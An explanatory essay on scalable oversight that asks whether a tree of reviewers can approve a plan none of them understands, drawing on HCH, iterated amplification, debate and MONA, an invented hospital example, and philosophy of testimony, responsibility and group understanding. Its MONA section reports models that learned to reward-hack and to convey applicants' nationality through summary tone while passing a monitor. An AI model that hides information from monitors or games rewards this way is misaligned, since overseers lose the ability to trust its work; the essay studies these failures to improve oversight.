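# Can a group of reviewers endorse a plan that none of its members understands?

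## How a tree of reviewers approves a plan

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Developers train language models partly by having people rate or compare answers, then shifting the model towards the answers they preferred. This works only as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), once models overtake their supervisors, the feedback becomes unreliable and can reward behaviour that merely looks right. Some tasks are also so large that no one person can take in enough of the material to judge how well an AI system is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale" and include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network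 among them. People can wait to see the results, but this is slow. For the design of a public transit system, Christiano et al. put the delay at ten years for each new data point.

Some proposals keep human judgement but divide the work among several people. The overseer of a plan is whoever's approval decides whether the plan goes ahead, or whether the AI system that wrote it earns a reward in training. A decomposed overseer is a group of reviewers who each judge only part of the plan. The reviewers usually form a tree. The leaf reviewers, at the bottom, judge the smallest pieces without consulting anyone, and the root reviewer, at the top, gives the final verdict after hearing from the reviewers below.

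Related systems already exist on a small scale. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) break a request for a website into a tree of small choices, so that a non-expert can steer the result "without needing a holistic understanding of the entire scope". In tests mostly with simulated users, the share of the user's intended requirements included in the final specification rose from 36% to 55% for one model, and by less for two others. This is a milder case than a group endorsing a plan that no member understands, because a single user makes all the choices, and they are about what the user wants rather than whether a finished plan is safe.

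### Approval instead of results

Rewarding an AI system for results instead of relying on reviewers' approval can lead to reward hacking, in which the system earns a high score in a way its designers would reject if they understood it.

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed a different arrangement, approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating rather than aiming at an outcome. In chess, it would make the moves its overseer thinks good, even where a better move exists, so its decisions are limited by the ability of the agent or the overseer, whichever is weaker. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes in the set-up to do less harm than they would in an agent that pursues a goal. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent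 behaves carelessly and someone will probably notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error. To raise the limit, he proposed starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthening both together.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) names Christiano's agents as a forerunner of its training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise its present reward plus the reward it can expect later. MONA replaces the later reward with an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to take actions that help only later, provided the overseer can see in advance why they would help. The overseer must not base the estimate on the action's actual results, because the agent would then be rewarded again for schemes that nobody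 foresaw.

In one of their experiments, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, with a monitor checking its work, and then decided each case from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Models trained in the ordinary way satisfied the monitor but still conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances as sound for a Welsh applicant and worrying for an English one. Models trained with MONA on the same rewards did not do this. They began to do it when the researchers derived the approval from how a frozen copy of the model went on to decide the case. MONA also does not prevent deceptions that need only one step, such as flattering the user.

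However, good approval is hard to obtain. In a toy world where an agent can block a camera and score twice, the released MONA results show a reward-hacking rate of 91.5% under ordinary training and zero with exact approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact approval with a trained classifier. The best run still showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Heath's training runs were short, and he attributes the gap to undertraining.

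MONA is meant to ensure that the agent learns only strategies its overseer understands, but a single overseer may reject good strategies that they don't understand. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol, played a move in their second game that baffled top players and later proved brilliant; no overseer would have approved it beforehand. To strengthen oversight, Farquhar and colleagues consider letting the overseer delegate to a prediction market or a research team. The plans then make sense to the market or the team, but not necessarily to the person who signs. In the loan case, they suggest, traders might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid the price up, and the overseer would pass on the approval without knowing the reason for it.

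### A person who consults copies of themselves

The standard idealisation of a tree-shaped overseer is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an abbreviation that contains itself. Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, offered it as the most precise account he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly what the person would conclude with far more thought than they have time for. It is easiest to build up by depth:

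- At depth 0, a person receives a question, thinks for a fixed time (an hour, say) and answers alone. Call the answer to question q H₀(q).
- At depth 1, the same person has the same hour but may also write down subquestions. Each comes back with the answer that a depth-0 copy of the person would give. The person reads these and writes an answer to the original question.
- At depth n, the person consults copies at depth n−1. Hₙ(q) is what the person answers to q when every subquestion s returns Hₙ₋₁(s).
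- HCH itself is the unlimited tree, in which every copy can consult further copies.

Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in an interview with Daniel Filan. Someone deciding where to go on holiday sends one copy of themselves to look up the price of flights, another to compare climates and another to read the travel restrictions, and then decides from what they report. Nobody could run the full version, because people can't be copied. Rafael Harth also observed, in a comment on Christiano's post, that time would have to stop for the person while the copies work.

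Another commenter, cousin_it, asked what a tree of ten levels could do if each person had one day and ten subquestions. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion people and do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that a slightly strengthened version might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is too short to become fluent in calculus. They could both be right, in which case the tree would produce the theory even though nobody in it had time to learn the mathematics.

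Christiano's own definition does not mention depth, so it does not always pick out a single question-answering machine. He imagines a man, Hugh, with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. This is an equation with the machine on both sides, and it can have many solutions or none. If Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats the reply, any machine fits the definition. If he asks the machine the same yes-or-no question and reports the opposite, no machine fits. cousin_it raised a worse possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, so that it reproduces itself at every level. Christiano, replying as paulfchristiano, agreed that the definition allows a whole class of solutions when chains of subquestions need never end, and that ruling out a bad one would take separate work.

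The commenter Vaniver described a Hugh who avoids the trouble. He answers what he can unaided and splits anything harder into simpler questions, perhaps noting on each how far the splitting has gone. If every chain of subquestions reaches a question that Hugh answers alone, those answers determine the ones above them, so there is only one solution. Building the tree by depth also gives a unique answer at each depth, because Hugh consults nobody at depth 0. But the answers may still not settle as the tree deepens. For example, the contrary Hugh's answer switches between yes and no with each added level. None of this affects a review that people could carry out, because it would have only a few levels. It matters more for attempts to approximate the unlimited tree with a trained model.

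### Training a model to imitate the tree

Christiano and colleagues propose a method called iterated amplification, which starts with a human expert, H, and a model, X. Given a question, H thinks of a useful subquestion and reads X's answer to it. H repeats this a fixed number of times, then answers the original question. This step is amplification, which strengthens a person by letting them hand subquestions to copies of themselves or to AI assistants. In the next step, distillation, the developers train X to directly produce the answers that H and X reached together. The improved X then becomes H's assistant, and the cycle repeats.

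X answers at random at first, so H ignores it and X learns to imitate H working alone. In the next round, copies of X help H, and X learns to imitate a small team. According to a comment on Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, if H consults two copies of the model in each round and the first model is useless, then after n rounds the model is imitating a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. Ten rounds give 1,023 people and thirty give more than a billion. These numbers don't measure how good the imitation is. Hubinger (2020) points out in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that the process reaches HCH only with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time.

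Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is applied many times. This was broken into finding where the item lands after half the shuffles, then where it goes after the other half. The models learned all five puzzles almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposition procedure, while ordinary training used tens of millions of labelled examples. These results support the claim that the training loop is stable and can bootstrap itself without an answer key. They don't test whether people can break up a hard real-world question, because a hand-written program played the part of H, as the researchers note. Cotra's summary also treats that ability as an assumption, along with the assumptions that neither amplification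 nor distillation introduces new aims.

To save the expert's time, the researchers train a second model to imitate H's part, which is to choose subquestions and combine answers, so a "human" tree may contain very little human work. Distillation then discards the tree, and the finished model may reach its answers by a quite different route, including rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. With a live tree, an auditor can find the leaf reviewer who passed a particular piece and ask her why, but a distilled model gives the auditor only a prediction of what the tree would have concluded, which the auditor has to trust as well as the tree.

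In debate, the best-known alternative to amplification, two AI models argue against each other before a human judge. They follow a single path down the tree of subquestions until they reach a point the judge can check. The answers come from debaters trained with rewards for defending one side, rather than from an independent copy of the model for each subquestion, as in amplification.

### A hospital's forty-part plan

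Christiano and colleagues sketch how the choice between two transit designs might be split into smaller questions. The person at the top asks which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. Each question divides again, down to details such as what comparable projects cost to build. Combining the answers takes value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable, as well as facts.

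In an invented example with the same structure, a hospital wants to replace its power supply and its medication systems in one project, without closing. An AI system has written the plan, which runs to 600 pages in 40 parts. Nobody on the staff knows enough about both high-voltage switchgear and infusion pumps to judge all of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) recommends dividing supervision among specialists when no single expert can verify the whole. The hospital appoints 46 reviewers: one root, five middle reviewers and 40 leaves. The middle reviewers cover power, medication, computer networks, building work and staffing, and each has eight leaves below. In HCH terms, the leaves are at depth 0, the middle reviewers at depth 1 and the root at depth 2, although these are 46 different people and not copies of one person.

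The root reviewer is the hospital's chief operating officer. The board has asked her whether the plan is safe to carry out. She has read a two-page summary, and she splits the board's question into five. In one of them, she asks the medication reviewer, a senior pharmacist, whether patients will keep getting the right medicines throughout the changeover.

The pharmacist sees that question and the titles of the eight parts in his area, and he writes a question about each part. Part 17 deals with the ward cabinets, which are locked, computer-controlled cupboards where nurses get drugs. He asks whether nurses can still get drugs out of the new cabinets if a ward loses power.

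This question goes to a leaf reviewer, a nurse who has worked with such cabinets for years. She reads only the fifteen pages of part 17. She learns that each cabinet has a battery that lasts four hours, that the longest planned outage is two hours, and that staff can fetch a key from the pharmacy if a battery fails. She checks the battery figure against the manufacturer's data sheet at the back. She answers yes and gives the reason in one sentence.

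The pharmacist receives her answer and seven others, all yes. He does not open part 17. His job is to decide whether patients will get their medicines if all eight answers are correct, and he decides that they will. He tells the chief operating officer in one line that supply continues on every ward, with a manual fallback. The line doesn't mention the four hours, the two hours or the key. The chief operating officer reads five such lines, finds no conflicts between them, and tells the board yes.

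Suppose all 46 reviewers were honest and careful, and each answered their own question correctly. The nurse knows why the cabinets will open, but not why the power is going off or who worked out that it would be off for at most two hours. The pharmacist knows that the cabinets will open but not for how long. The chief operating officer has never heard of the batteries. None of the 46 could tell a board member how the new power supply and the new medication systems depend on each other, or what else would have to change if an outage lasted five hours, and they might all have missed a danger that arises from how two parts of the plan interact. The board then has to decide whether to treat the plan as approved when the reviewers at the root and every leaf said yes but nobody could explain it.

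## What an approval has to establish

The hospital board has its chief operating officer's approval and must decide whether to act on it. That depends on what the board wants the approval for, because an approval can serve three purposes. It can be evidence that the plan is good. It can authorise the plan, meaning that someone with the right to permit it does so and becomes answerable for the decision. It can also be an informed endorsement, meaning that the person approving the plan understands it and the reasons for it.

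When one competent person reads, understands and signs a short plan, the signature does all three jobs, so people rarely need to tell them apart. With a larger plan, one person's approval may do only some of them. A retired engineer could give the board excellent evidence about the new switchgear, but she can't authorise its installation. A chairman who signs whatever reaches his desk authorises the plan without adding any evidence.

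### Evidence that the plan is good

An approval is evidence of safety if the reviewers are more likely to approve a safe plan than an unsafe one. Its strength depends largely on how often they approve unsafe ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten plans of this kind is unsafe and that the reviewers approve 95% of the safe ones. If they also approve 20% of the unsafe ones, the chance that a plan with their approval is unsafe is

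(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%.

If they approve 80% of the unsafe ones, the chance is 8.6%. The board started from 10%, so it has learned very little.

An approval can be good evidence even if nobody understands the whole plan, because understanding isn't part of this calculation. A tree whose members each see a fragment could have a lower rate of false approvals than an expert who understands the whole plan, for example if the expert helped design it. The test is whether these reviewers would have rejected a bad plan. The board can check how they handled earlier plans with known faults, as long as those faults resemble the ones the present plan might have. Reviewers who find every weak battery may still miss interaction hazards, which are dangers that arise only from several parts together.

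Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that it is often rational to believe something on the word of people whose reasoning one can't follow. He imagines an expert, A, who has evidence for a claim, and a layperson, B, who has good reasons to think that A has it. B has not done A's research and may lack the talent to do it. B can't judge how good A's evidence is and perhaps can't even understand it. Hardwig holds that B's belief is still rational, because otherwise most of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the society learned more. A person who insisted on checking everything himself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred to experts.

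His main example is a physics article with 99 authors, which reported an experiment on charmed particles at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the right kind. No single person could have done this, and many contributors to such an article don't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. The few who drafted the text understood the data best, but even they did not necessarily understand the whole experiment.

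Hardwig reduces such cases to a pattern that closely resembles a tree of reviewers:

- A knows that m, and B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows m, and also knows that if m is true, so is o.
- D knows that B knows n and that C knows o, and also knows that if n and o are both true, so is p.
- E knows that D knows p.

In the hospital, the nurse is A, the pharmacist is C, the chief operating officer is D and the board is E. Nobody has all the evidence for p, the claim that the plan is safe. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence or perhaps fully understanding it, or only the five together know it. He leaves the choice to the reader. On either view, a tree's approval could be as respectable as much published science. Whether a group can also understand what its members don't is a separate question.

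However, the pattern requires each person who combines answers to know a rule that takes them from those answers to their own. C and D each know one, but the hospital has not met this requirement. The pharmacist arguably has such a rule, since he decided that patients would get their medicines if all eight answers were correct. The chief operating officer only read five one-line reports and found no conflict between them. To know that the plan is safe if all five reports are true, she would also have to know that there are no dangers outside the areas they cover or from interactions between those areas. The board can therefore add a second test by asking, wherever someone combines verdicts, who knows that the conclusion follows from them and how that person knows it.

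The same pattern shows why 46 approvals are not 46 pieces of evidence. Hardwig points out that the case for a claim gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence for it, and that a chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence. He therefore doesn't call B's reasons "evidence" for the claim, though he accepts that others would. The pharmacist's approval relies on the nurse's approval of the batteries, so it doesn't confirm hers. If she misread the data sheet, nobody above her in the chain will notice.

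Hardwig also recognizes limits to deference. Laypeople can't defer if they can't find out who the experts are, and they have no rational way to pick a side when the best experts disagree. It can also be rational to refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can ignore the motive and test the argument. A board that can't follow the reasoning should therefore ask more about the reviewers: who chose them, who pays them, and whether the AI system that wrote the plan influenced what they read. Good answers are harder to get when the reviewers are AI models. A patient can ask other doctors about a cardiologist, but asking one copy of a model about another is a weak check because they are likely to share blind spots.

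### Authorisation by someone who will answer for it

Authorisation depends more on a person's position than on their knowledge. The hospital's rules allow the board to permit the project, and would do so even if its members had understood nothing. But permission is of little use to anyone else unless somebody will be held accountable for it, and dividing a review makes that difficult.

So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this "the problem of many hands". He argued that the usual solutions, holding either the person at the top or the whole organisation responsible, distort the idea of moral responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person did and what excuse they had.

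Suppose an outage lasts five hours, the cabinet batteries run out, the nurses can't get the key in time and a patient dies. The nurse who reviewed part 17 can say that the plan gave two hours as the longest planned outage. The pharmacist never opened part 17, and the chief operating officer had never heard of the batteries. Each can honestly plead ignorance and add that any other careful reviewer in the same role would have approved the plan too.

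In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues against some of these excuses. On the standard view, a person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was one of its causes and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. He argues that "someone else would have done the same" can't be a valid excuse, because everyone involved could use it and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance excuses a person only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who didn't foresee a particular mistake can still be responsible if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

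The nurse has a good excuse. The chief operating officer has a poor one, because anyone who splits a plan five ways should expect that reviewers who each see one part may miss something. She can be answerable for relying on a review that was likely to miss the danger, even though she didn't understand the plan. The person who authorises a plan therefore has to know how the review worked and what it was likely to miss, but authorisation doesn't require global comprehension, which is one person's understanding of how the whole plan works.

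Thompson accepts that the harm an organisation does can far exceed the sum of its members' faults, even after an inquiry has found them all. He also warns against letting officials "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences. His remedy is to name people in advance who must oversee the organisation's structure and, when it is defective, change it or recommend changes. If they fail to do so and a disaster follows, everyone knows whom to blame. These overseers need to be independent and also to know the organisation well, but these needs conflict because the best information tends to come from friends inside it. Thompson admits the irony of addressing a problem of too many people by adding more, though with clearer duties.

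For a tree of reviewers, the equivalent is a person accountable for how the plan was divided, what questions each reviewer received and what was lost between levels. The hospital has nobody in this role. The chief operating officer and the pharmacist each wrote the questions for the level below, and no one checked them. If most of the reviewers are AI assistants, fewer people can be held accountable, and more of the responsibility falls on whoever set up the tree.

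The test for authorisation is to write down, before work starts, who can stop the project and who will answer for which decisions if it goes wrong. Those people should then confirm that they accept these roles. If the only answer is that the process approved the plan, nobody has authorised it in this sense. Responsibility is much harder to settle afterwards. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 published a report that deliberately blamed no individual. Thompson quotes one of its co-chairs as saying that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart".

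### Informed endorsement

By definition, an informed endorsement requires someone who understands the plan. It remains an open question how much that person has to understand, and whether a board should care about endorsement when it already has good evidence and a responsible person's signature.

Medical ethics treats understanding as part of consent. The Belmont Report of 1979, a statement of principles for research on human subjects in the United States, lists three elements of consent: information, comprehension, and voluntariness. A patient who signs the form but has misunderstood the operation has not given informed consent. By the same standard, giving forty reviewers fifteen pages each of a 600-page plan does not inform any of them about the whole plan.

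But a patient doesn't have to understand surgery to consent to it. She has to know what the surgeon intends to do, what the main risks are and what else she could choose. This is far less than understanding the whole plan, and the chief operating officer could have learned that much. She would have needed to hear that the ward cabinets will run on batteries for up to two hours, that the batteries last four hours, what staff will do if the work overruns, and what it would cost to close the wards in turn instead. The nurse knew about the batteries, but the pharmacist left them out of his one-line report. So the obstacle to endorsement was partly the reporting rule, not just the size of the plan.

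In medicine, consent protects a person's control over what happens to their own body. In the hospital, the patients on the wards carry most of the risk, and none of the 46 reviewers can consent on their behalf merely by finding the plan safe. Even a well-informed approval would not excuse the hospital from telling the patients.

A second argument for understanding comes from the debate over moral deference, which means adopting someone else's moral verdict without seeing the reasons for it. The debate applies to plans because they contain value judgements, such as which ward should lose power first. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the best-known case against deference, argues that normal adults have strong reasons not to defer to moral experts. Her *Moral Testimony* (2013) uses the example of eating meat. Taking a friend's word on whether animals can suffer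 seems fine, but it seems odd to ask her whether eating them is wrong and simply adopt her answer, even if she is right and you would gain knowledge by it.

Hills argues that a good person needs moral understanding as well as moral knowledge. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills adds a third who does so because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but in her view his action lacks moral worth because he is responding to what he was told rather than to the reasons that make the action right.

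Hills's account of understanding can be used as a test. Someone who understands why a claim is true believes it and knows the reason. They can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reason, and supply the reason when given the conclusion, both for the claim itself and in similar cases. Hills was writing about moral claims, but the test applies easily to a plan. The board could ask the chief operating officer why it is acceptable for the wards to lose power, and then whether it would still be acceptable if the outage lasted five hours or the ward were intensive care. The chief operating officer in the example couldn't answer the first question. Someone who had memorised a good summary might manage it, but would struggle with the others.

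One weakness of the test is that people can judge a plan correctly but explain their judgment badly. Sliwa (2017) argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. A nurse who has worked through a blackout might see at once that a plan would endanger patients but struggle to explain why, and a fluent manager might give a good explanation of a bad plan. It would be sensible to give people's verdicts on the altered cases more weight than the quality of their explanations.

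The best-known defence of deference, *A defense of moral deference* (Enoch, 2014), starts from a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. It follows that deferring to someone who is more likely to judge a moral question correctly is sometimes permissible, sometimes admirable and sometimes required. On this argument, a chief operating officer who overruled a more reliable ethics committee because she wanted to act on her own reasons would expose patients to extra risk for the sake of her own moral standing.

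Enoch agrees that there is something "fishy" about deference. In the version posted as *Moral Deference*, he traces this to the emotions that often go with moral judgements, which are about particular good or bad things, such as a patient in pain, rather than wrongness in the abstract. He also suggests that the unease is one case of a wider discomfort with opaque evidence in moral matters. An approval from the top of a tree is this kind of evidence, so people will probably dislike relying on it even where they should.

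Hills and Enoch hold compatible views of deference. Hills claims that it falls short of an ideal, not that it is always wrong. She accepts that people who lack full moral understanding may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it, and who Jones thinks should take the word of the women around him. Enoch claims that deference can be the right thing to do. His argument gives the board a reason to act on a reliable tree's verdict, without giving anyone in the tree a grasp of the reasons. Hills's argument shows that such an approval lacks something, but not that the plan is any more likely to fail.

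A report from one person to another can contain more than a verdict. Boyd, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, argues that testimony can pass on moral understanding when speaker and listener cooperate. A tree could do this if reviewers sent reasons upward and stayed available for questions. The root reviewer would need more time, and she would run out in a large enough tree, but many real plans are small enough for her to learn the most important considerations.

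### Whether the tree's judgement is the person's own

Christiano proposed that HCH, the tree of copies, captures a person's "enlightened judgment". If it does, then when HCH approves a plan, the person at the root has in effect approved it herself, and it matters less that she doesn't understand it now.

This view has some merit, because people already rely on conclusions whose grounds they have forgotten. A mathematician may use a lemma she proved years ago even if she can't recall the proof, and nobody says she is deferring to a stranger. An answer from a copy of herself is a little like a note from her past self, since both come from someone with her values and habits of thought and no reason to deceive her.

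Having one person think about a problem for a year is different from having many copies of her think about it for an hour each. By the sixth month, she has concepts that she lacked at the start, and they change which questions she asks. Every copy starts without those concepts. At 250 words a minute, a copy could read 15,000 words in its hour, with no time left to think about them. If a plan makes sense only to someone who has spent months learning a subject, no copy in the tree will understand it. The copies can write notes for one another, but each copy has only its hour to read and understand them.

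Christiano described a similar difficulty for the judge of a debate in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He imagined a clever judge who knows no calculus and must decide between two quantum physicists who disagree about an experiment. The judge can't form a reasonable picture of calculus or quantum mechanics during the debate, but is still supposed to reach the right verdict. Christiano could imagine this working but called it "an incredibly intimidating prospect". He also thought people have a poor record of using debate to bridge really large gaps in expertise, and that experiments could show whether better conditions would help.

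Thinking for a long time can also change what a person wants. Each copy starts its hour with her original values, which prevents her from drifting into views she would now find repugnant, but also prevents her values from improving. An extra year alone, an extra year among critics and a billion copies with an hour each might lead to three different verdicts. It isn't obvious which one would count as enlightened judgement, because each has some claim to be what she "really" thinks. She would have to choose which to follow using the understanding she has today.

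How much this objection matters again depends on what the approval is for. If the approval is meant as evidence, a tree only has to be as reliable as an expert, and it can be that reliable without resembling one person who thinks for longer. The objection is much more damaging to the claim that the root reviewer has endorsed the plan, because that claim depends on the tree's judgement being hers. The objection doesn't arise for the hospital, whose 46 reviewers are different people. The chief operating officer may have excellent reasons to trust the nurse, but they are the ordinary reasons for trusting an expert, and they don't make the nurse's opinion the officer's own considered view.

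### The price of refusing

A board could avoid all these difficulties by rejecting every plan that none of its members understands. Christiano illustrates the drawback with an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. As he told 80,000 Hours, the overseer can approve the plan and see whether the results are good, or refuse such plans and permanently rule out a large range of things that AI could do. He wanted to avoid both by rewarding a decision because the overseer understands why it is good, and he presented debate as a possible way to do so when no human judge could understand the full argument.

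An overseer who insists on understanding a plan may lose ground to a competitor who doesn't. Christiano said in the same interview that competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason there is a problem, since people who could take things slowly would have time to understand what they were doing.

How much a strict overseer gives up by insisting on understanding depends on what people need from AI. Christiano reports that some researchers expect to need it for only one safe action that greatly improves the situation, and they think such an action could stay within what people understand. If so, the overseer gives up little that matters. The accelerator example also leaves out a third choice, asking for a different design. The loss from insisting on understanding is then the difference in value between the best plan and the best plan that somebody can understand. For a particle accelerator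 this difference could be very large, or there might be no understandable design that works.

If insisting on a plan that reviewers can understand has serious drawbacks, that is a reason to go ahead without an informed endorsement. But it doesn't make the approval informed or give the board new evidence that the plan is safe. For the hospital, the drawbacks may be modest. The board could ask the AI system for a second plan that replaces the power supply first and the medication systems a year later, with each stage short enough for one person to follow. It would then know roughly what drawbacks to expect, perhaps another year with the old medication systems and two periods of disruption on the wards instead of one.

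## Whether a group can understand what no member understands

Hardwig left open whether the last person in a chain of experts knows the conclusion or only the whole chain does. Logicians have a precise definition of something close to knowledge held by a whole chain. Understanding is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about whether a group can understand something that none of its members understands.

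### What the reviewers know between them

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, treats information as a way of ruling things out. It starts from a set of possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. A person knows a claim if it is true in every world that they can't rule out. A group has distributed knowledge of a claim if it is true in every world that all the members together can't rule out. Write Rᵢ(w) for the worlds that member i can't rule out when w is the actual world. For a group G of n people, the worlds that remain are

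R_G(w) = R₁(w) ∩ R₂(w) ∩ … ∩ Rₙ(w),

and G has distributed knowledge of a claim at w if the claim is true in every world in R_G(w).

Suppose the nurse who reviewed part 17 knows p, that the ward cabinets run on four-hour batteries. An electrician who reviewed the new main switch knows that if a safety test fails, the power will stay off for five hours. He has never heard of the cabinets' batteries, but he knows that p implies q, where q is that the cabinets could lock during the work. There are four combinations to consider:

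- p and q are both true. Neither reviewer can rule this out.
- p is true and q is false. Only the electrician can rule this out.
- p is false and q is true. Only the nurse can rule this out.
- p and q are both false. Only the nurse can rule this out.

The nurse doesn't know q, because for all she knows the power will be back within four hours. The electrician doesn't know it either, because for all he knows the batteries last a day. Only the first combination is consistent with what the two reviewers know between them, so together they have distributed knowledge of q. Halpern and Moses give an abstract version of this example in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*. They define distributed knowledge as what someone would know if they knew everything that each member knows.

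Adding a reviewer cannot reduce a group's distributed knowledge, but it does not always increase it. In an example from *Comparing Knowledge* (2025), one person learns how a penny landed, another how a quarter landed, and a third only whether the two coins match. Any two have distributed knowledge of both coins, so the remaining person adds nothing. Similarly, two reviewers whose knowledge is complementary can have more distributed knowledge than forty whose knowledge overlaps.

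However, distributed knowledge is a long way from understanding. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (2025) describes it as hypothetical knowledge, which the members could gain if they combined what they know. In the hospital they don't combine it. The electrician was asked whether the switch could carry the hospital's load, and he correctly said yes. The pharmacist didn't pass on the battery life. So the reviewers had distributed knowledge of a danger and still approved the plan.

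Silence can add to what a group knows if its members have the right instructions. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) gives the example of two mothers, Alice and Betty, who each have a daughter. Each girl will phone home if she is at the playground without the other. If neither phones, Alice can conclude that if her daughter is there, so is Betty's, and Betty can conclude the reverse. Together they have distributed knowledge that either both girls are there or neither is. The electrician's superiors could learn nothing from his silence about the five hours, because nobody had asked him to report long outages.

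The definition also assumes perfect reasoning, because people in these models know every logical consequence of what they know. A mathematical theorem is true in every possible world, so everyone counts as knowing every theorem, including those that nobody has proved. The definition is therefore a poor guide to whether a group has connected its members' facts, as understanding requires. In *Group Understanding* (2021), Boyd suggests that someone who understands a claim must at least represent it and the reasons for it, get them right, and grasp how the reasons support it. A group can have distributed knowledge of a claim without anyone grasping how the reasons support it.

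### Views on which some member must understand

The most cautious view is that a group understands something only if all or most of its members do. On this view, the hospital's tree is not a case of group understanding. Boyd calls this the deflationary account and rejects it, partly because of a case about two historians. Celine thinks Rome fell because of barbarian invasions, and Tamika thinks it fell because of corruption. In the example, either cause would have been enough, so each historian partly understands why Rome fell. But they reject each other's explanations, so as a pair they have none. The case shows that a group can fail to understand something all its members understand. The hospital example requires a group to understand something none of its members does, which Boyd's case doesn't show.

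Khalifa and Goldberg (2025), in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, propose a weaker requirement. They regard talk of a scientific community's understanding as a useful fiction, appropriate when at least one member understands the subject, partly thanks to the community, and has communicated this understanding in the way the community expects, usually by publishing. They are willing to say that astronomers understood planetary orbits in 1543, because Copernicus did and had published his theory, even though most of his colleagues rejected it.

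But somebody has to understand. Khalifa and Goldberg imagine a laboratory thermometer that posts its readings on a website. If nobody in the team looks at the thermometer or the website, the team doesn't know the temperature and is only in a position to find out. By the same reasoning, the hospital's 600 pages and 46 written answers put people in a position to understand the plan, but nobody understands it yet. Khalifa and Goldberg limit their argument to whole disciplines, such as neuroscience, and take no position on smaller groups, so applying it to a hospital extends their view.

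### A theory that nobody in the group believes

Malfatti (2022) argues in *Understanding phenomena* that a group can understand something that none of its members understands. On her account, understanding a phenomenon means reasonably endorsing a sufficiently accurate representation of it, such as a theory or model, and knowing how to use that representation.

In Malfatti's main example, a school asks its science teachers to run an information desk on climate change. All of them privately deny that humans are warming the planet. They study the theory anyway, until they can explain it, draw conclusions from it and answer students' what-if questions. As a group they commit to it, because they think the group should follow the scientific community. She concludes that the group understands climate change but no individual teacher does, because each of them drops the theory when they leave the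 desk.

Even if Malfatti is right, her example differs from the hospital's, because each teacher can use the whole theory without endorsing it, while the reviewers all endorse a plan that none of them can use in full. She concedes in a note that her group can use the theory only in the sense that every member can. She suggests that one could change the example so that the group can do things its members can't do alone, and cites Boyd for a similar strategy.

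### How a group might grasp something

Boyd starts with the USS Palau, which had a serious malfunction on its way into port. The bridge crew anchored it safely, although no member could have done so alone or had all the necessary knowledge. He argues that if successful action is a sign of knowledge, the crew seems to have had knowledge. But extending this to understanding raises what he calls the problem of distributed grasping. Understanding requires someone to grasp how a claim and its reasons fit together, and it is hard to see how a group could do this when no member does. If the nurse has one reason and the electrician another, neither seems to grasp the link between the two.

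His answer begins with physical grasping. A man falls into a fast river and a friend throws him a rope. The current is too strong for the friend alone, so three more people take hold, and together they pull the man out. None of them could have held the rope alone, but the group held it and could steer it round obstacles. Boyd proposes that a group grasps a claim, p, and its relation to the reasons for it when two conditions hold:

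- The group represents p and the reasons for p. He leaves open how it does so.
- The members are "mutually p-reliant". They recognise that they are contributing to the shared goal of understanding p, and that they couldn't reach it alone.

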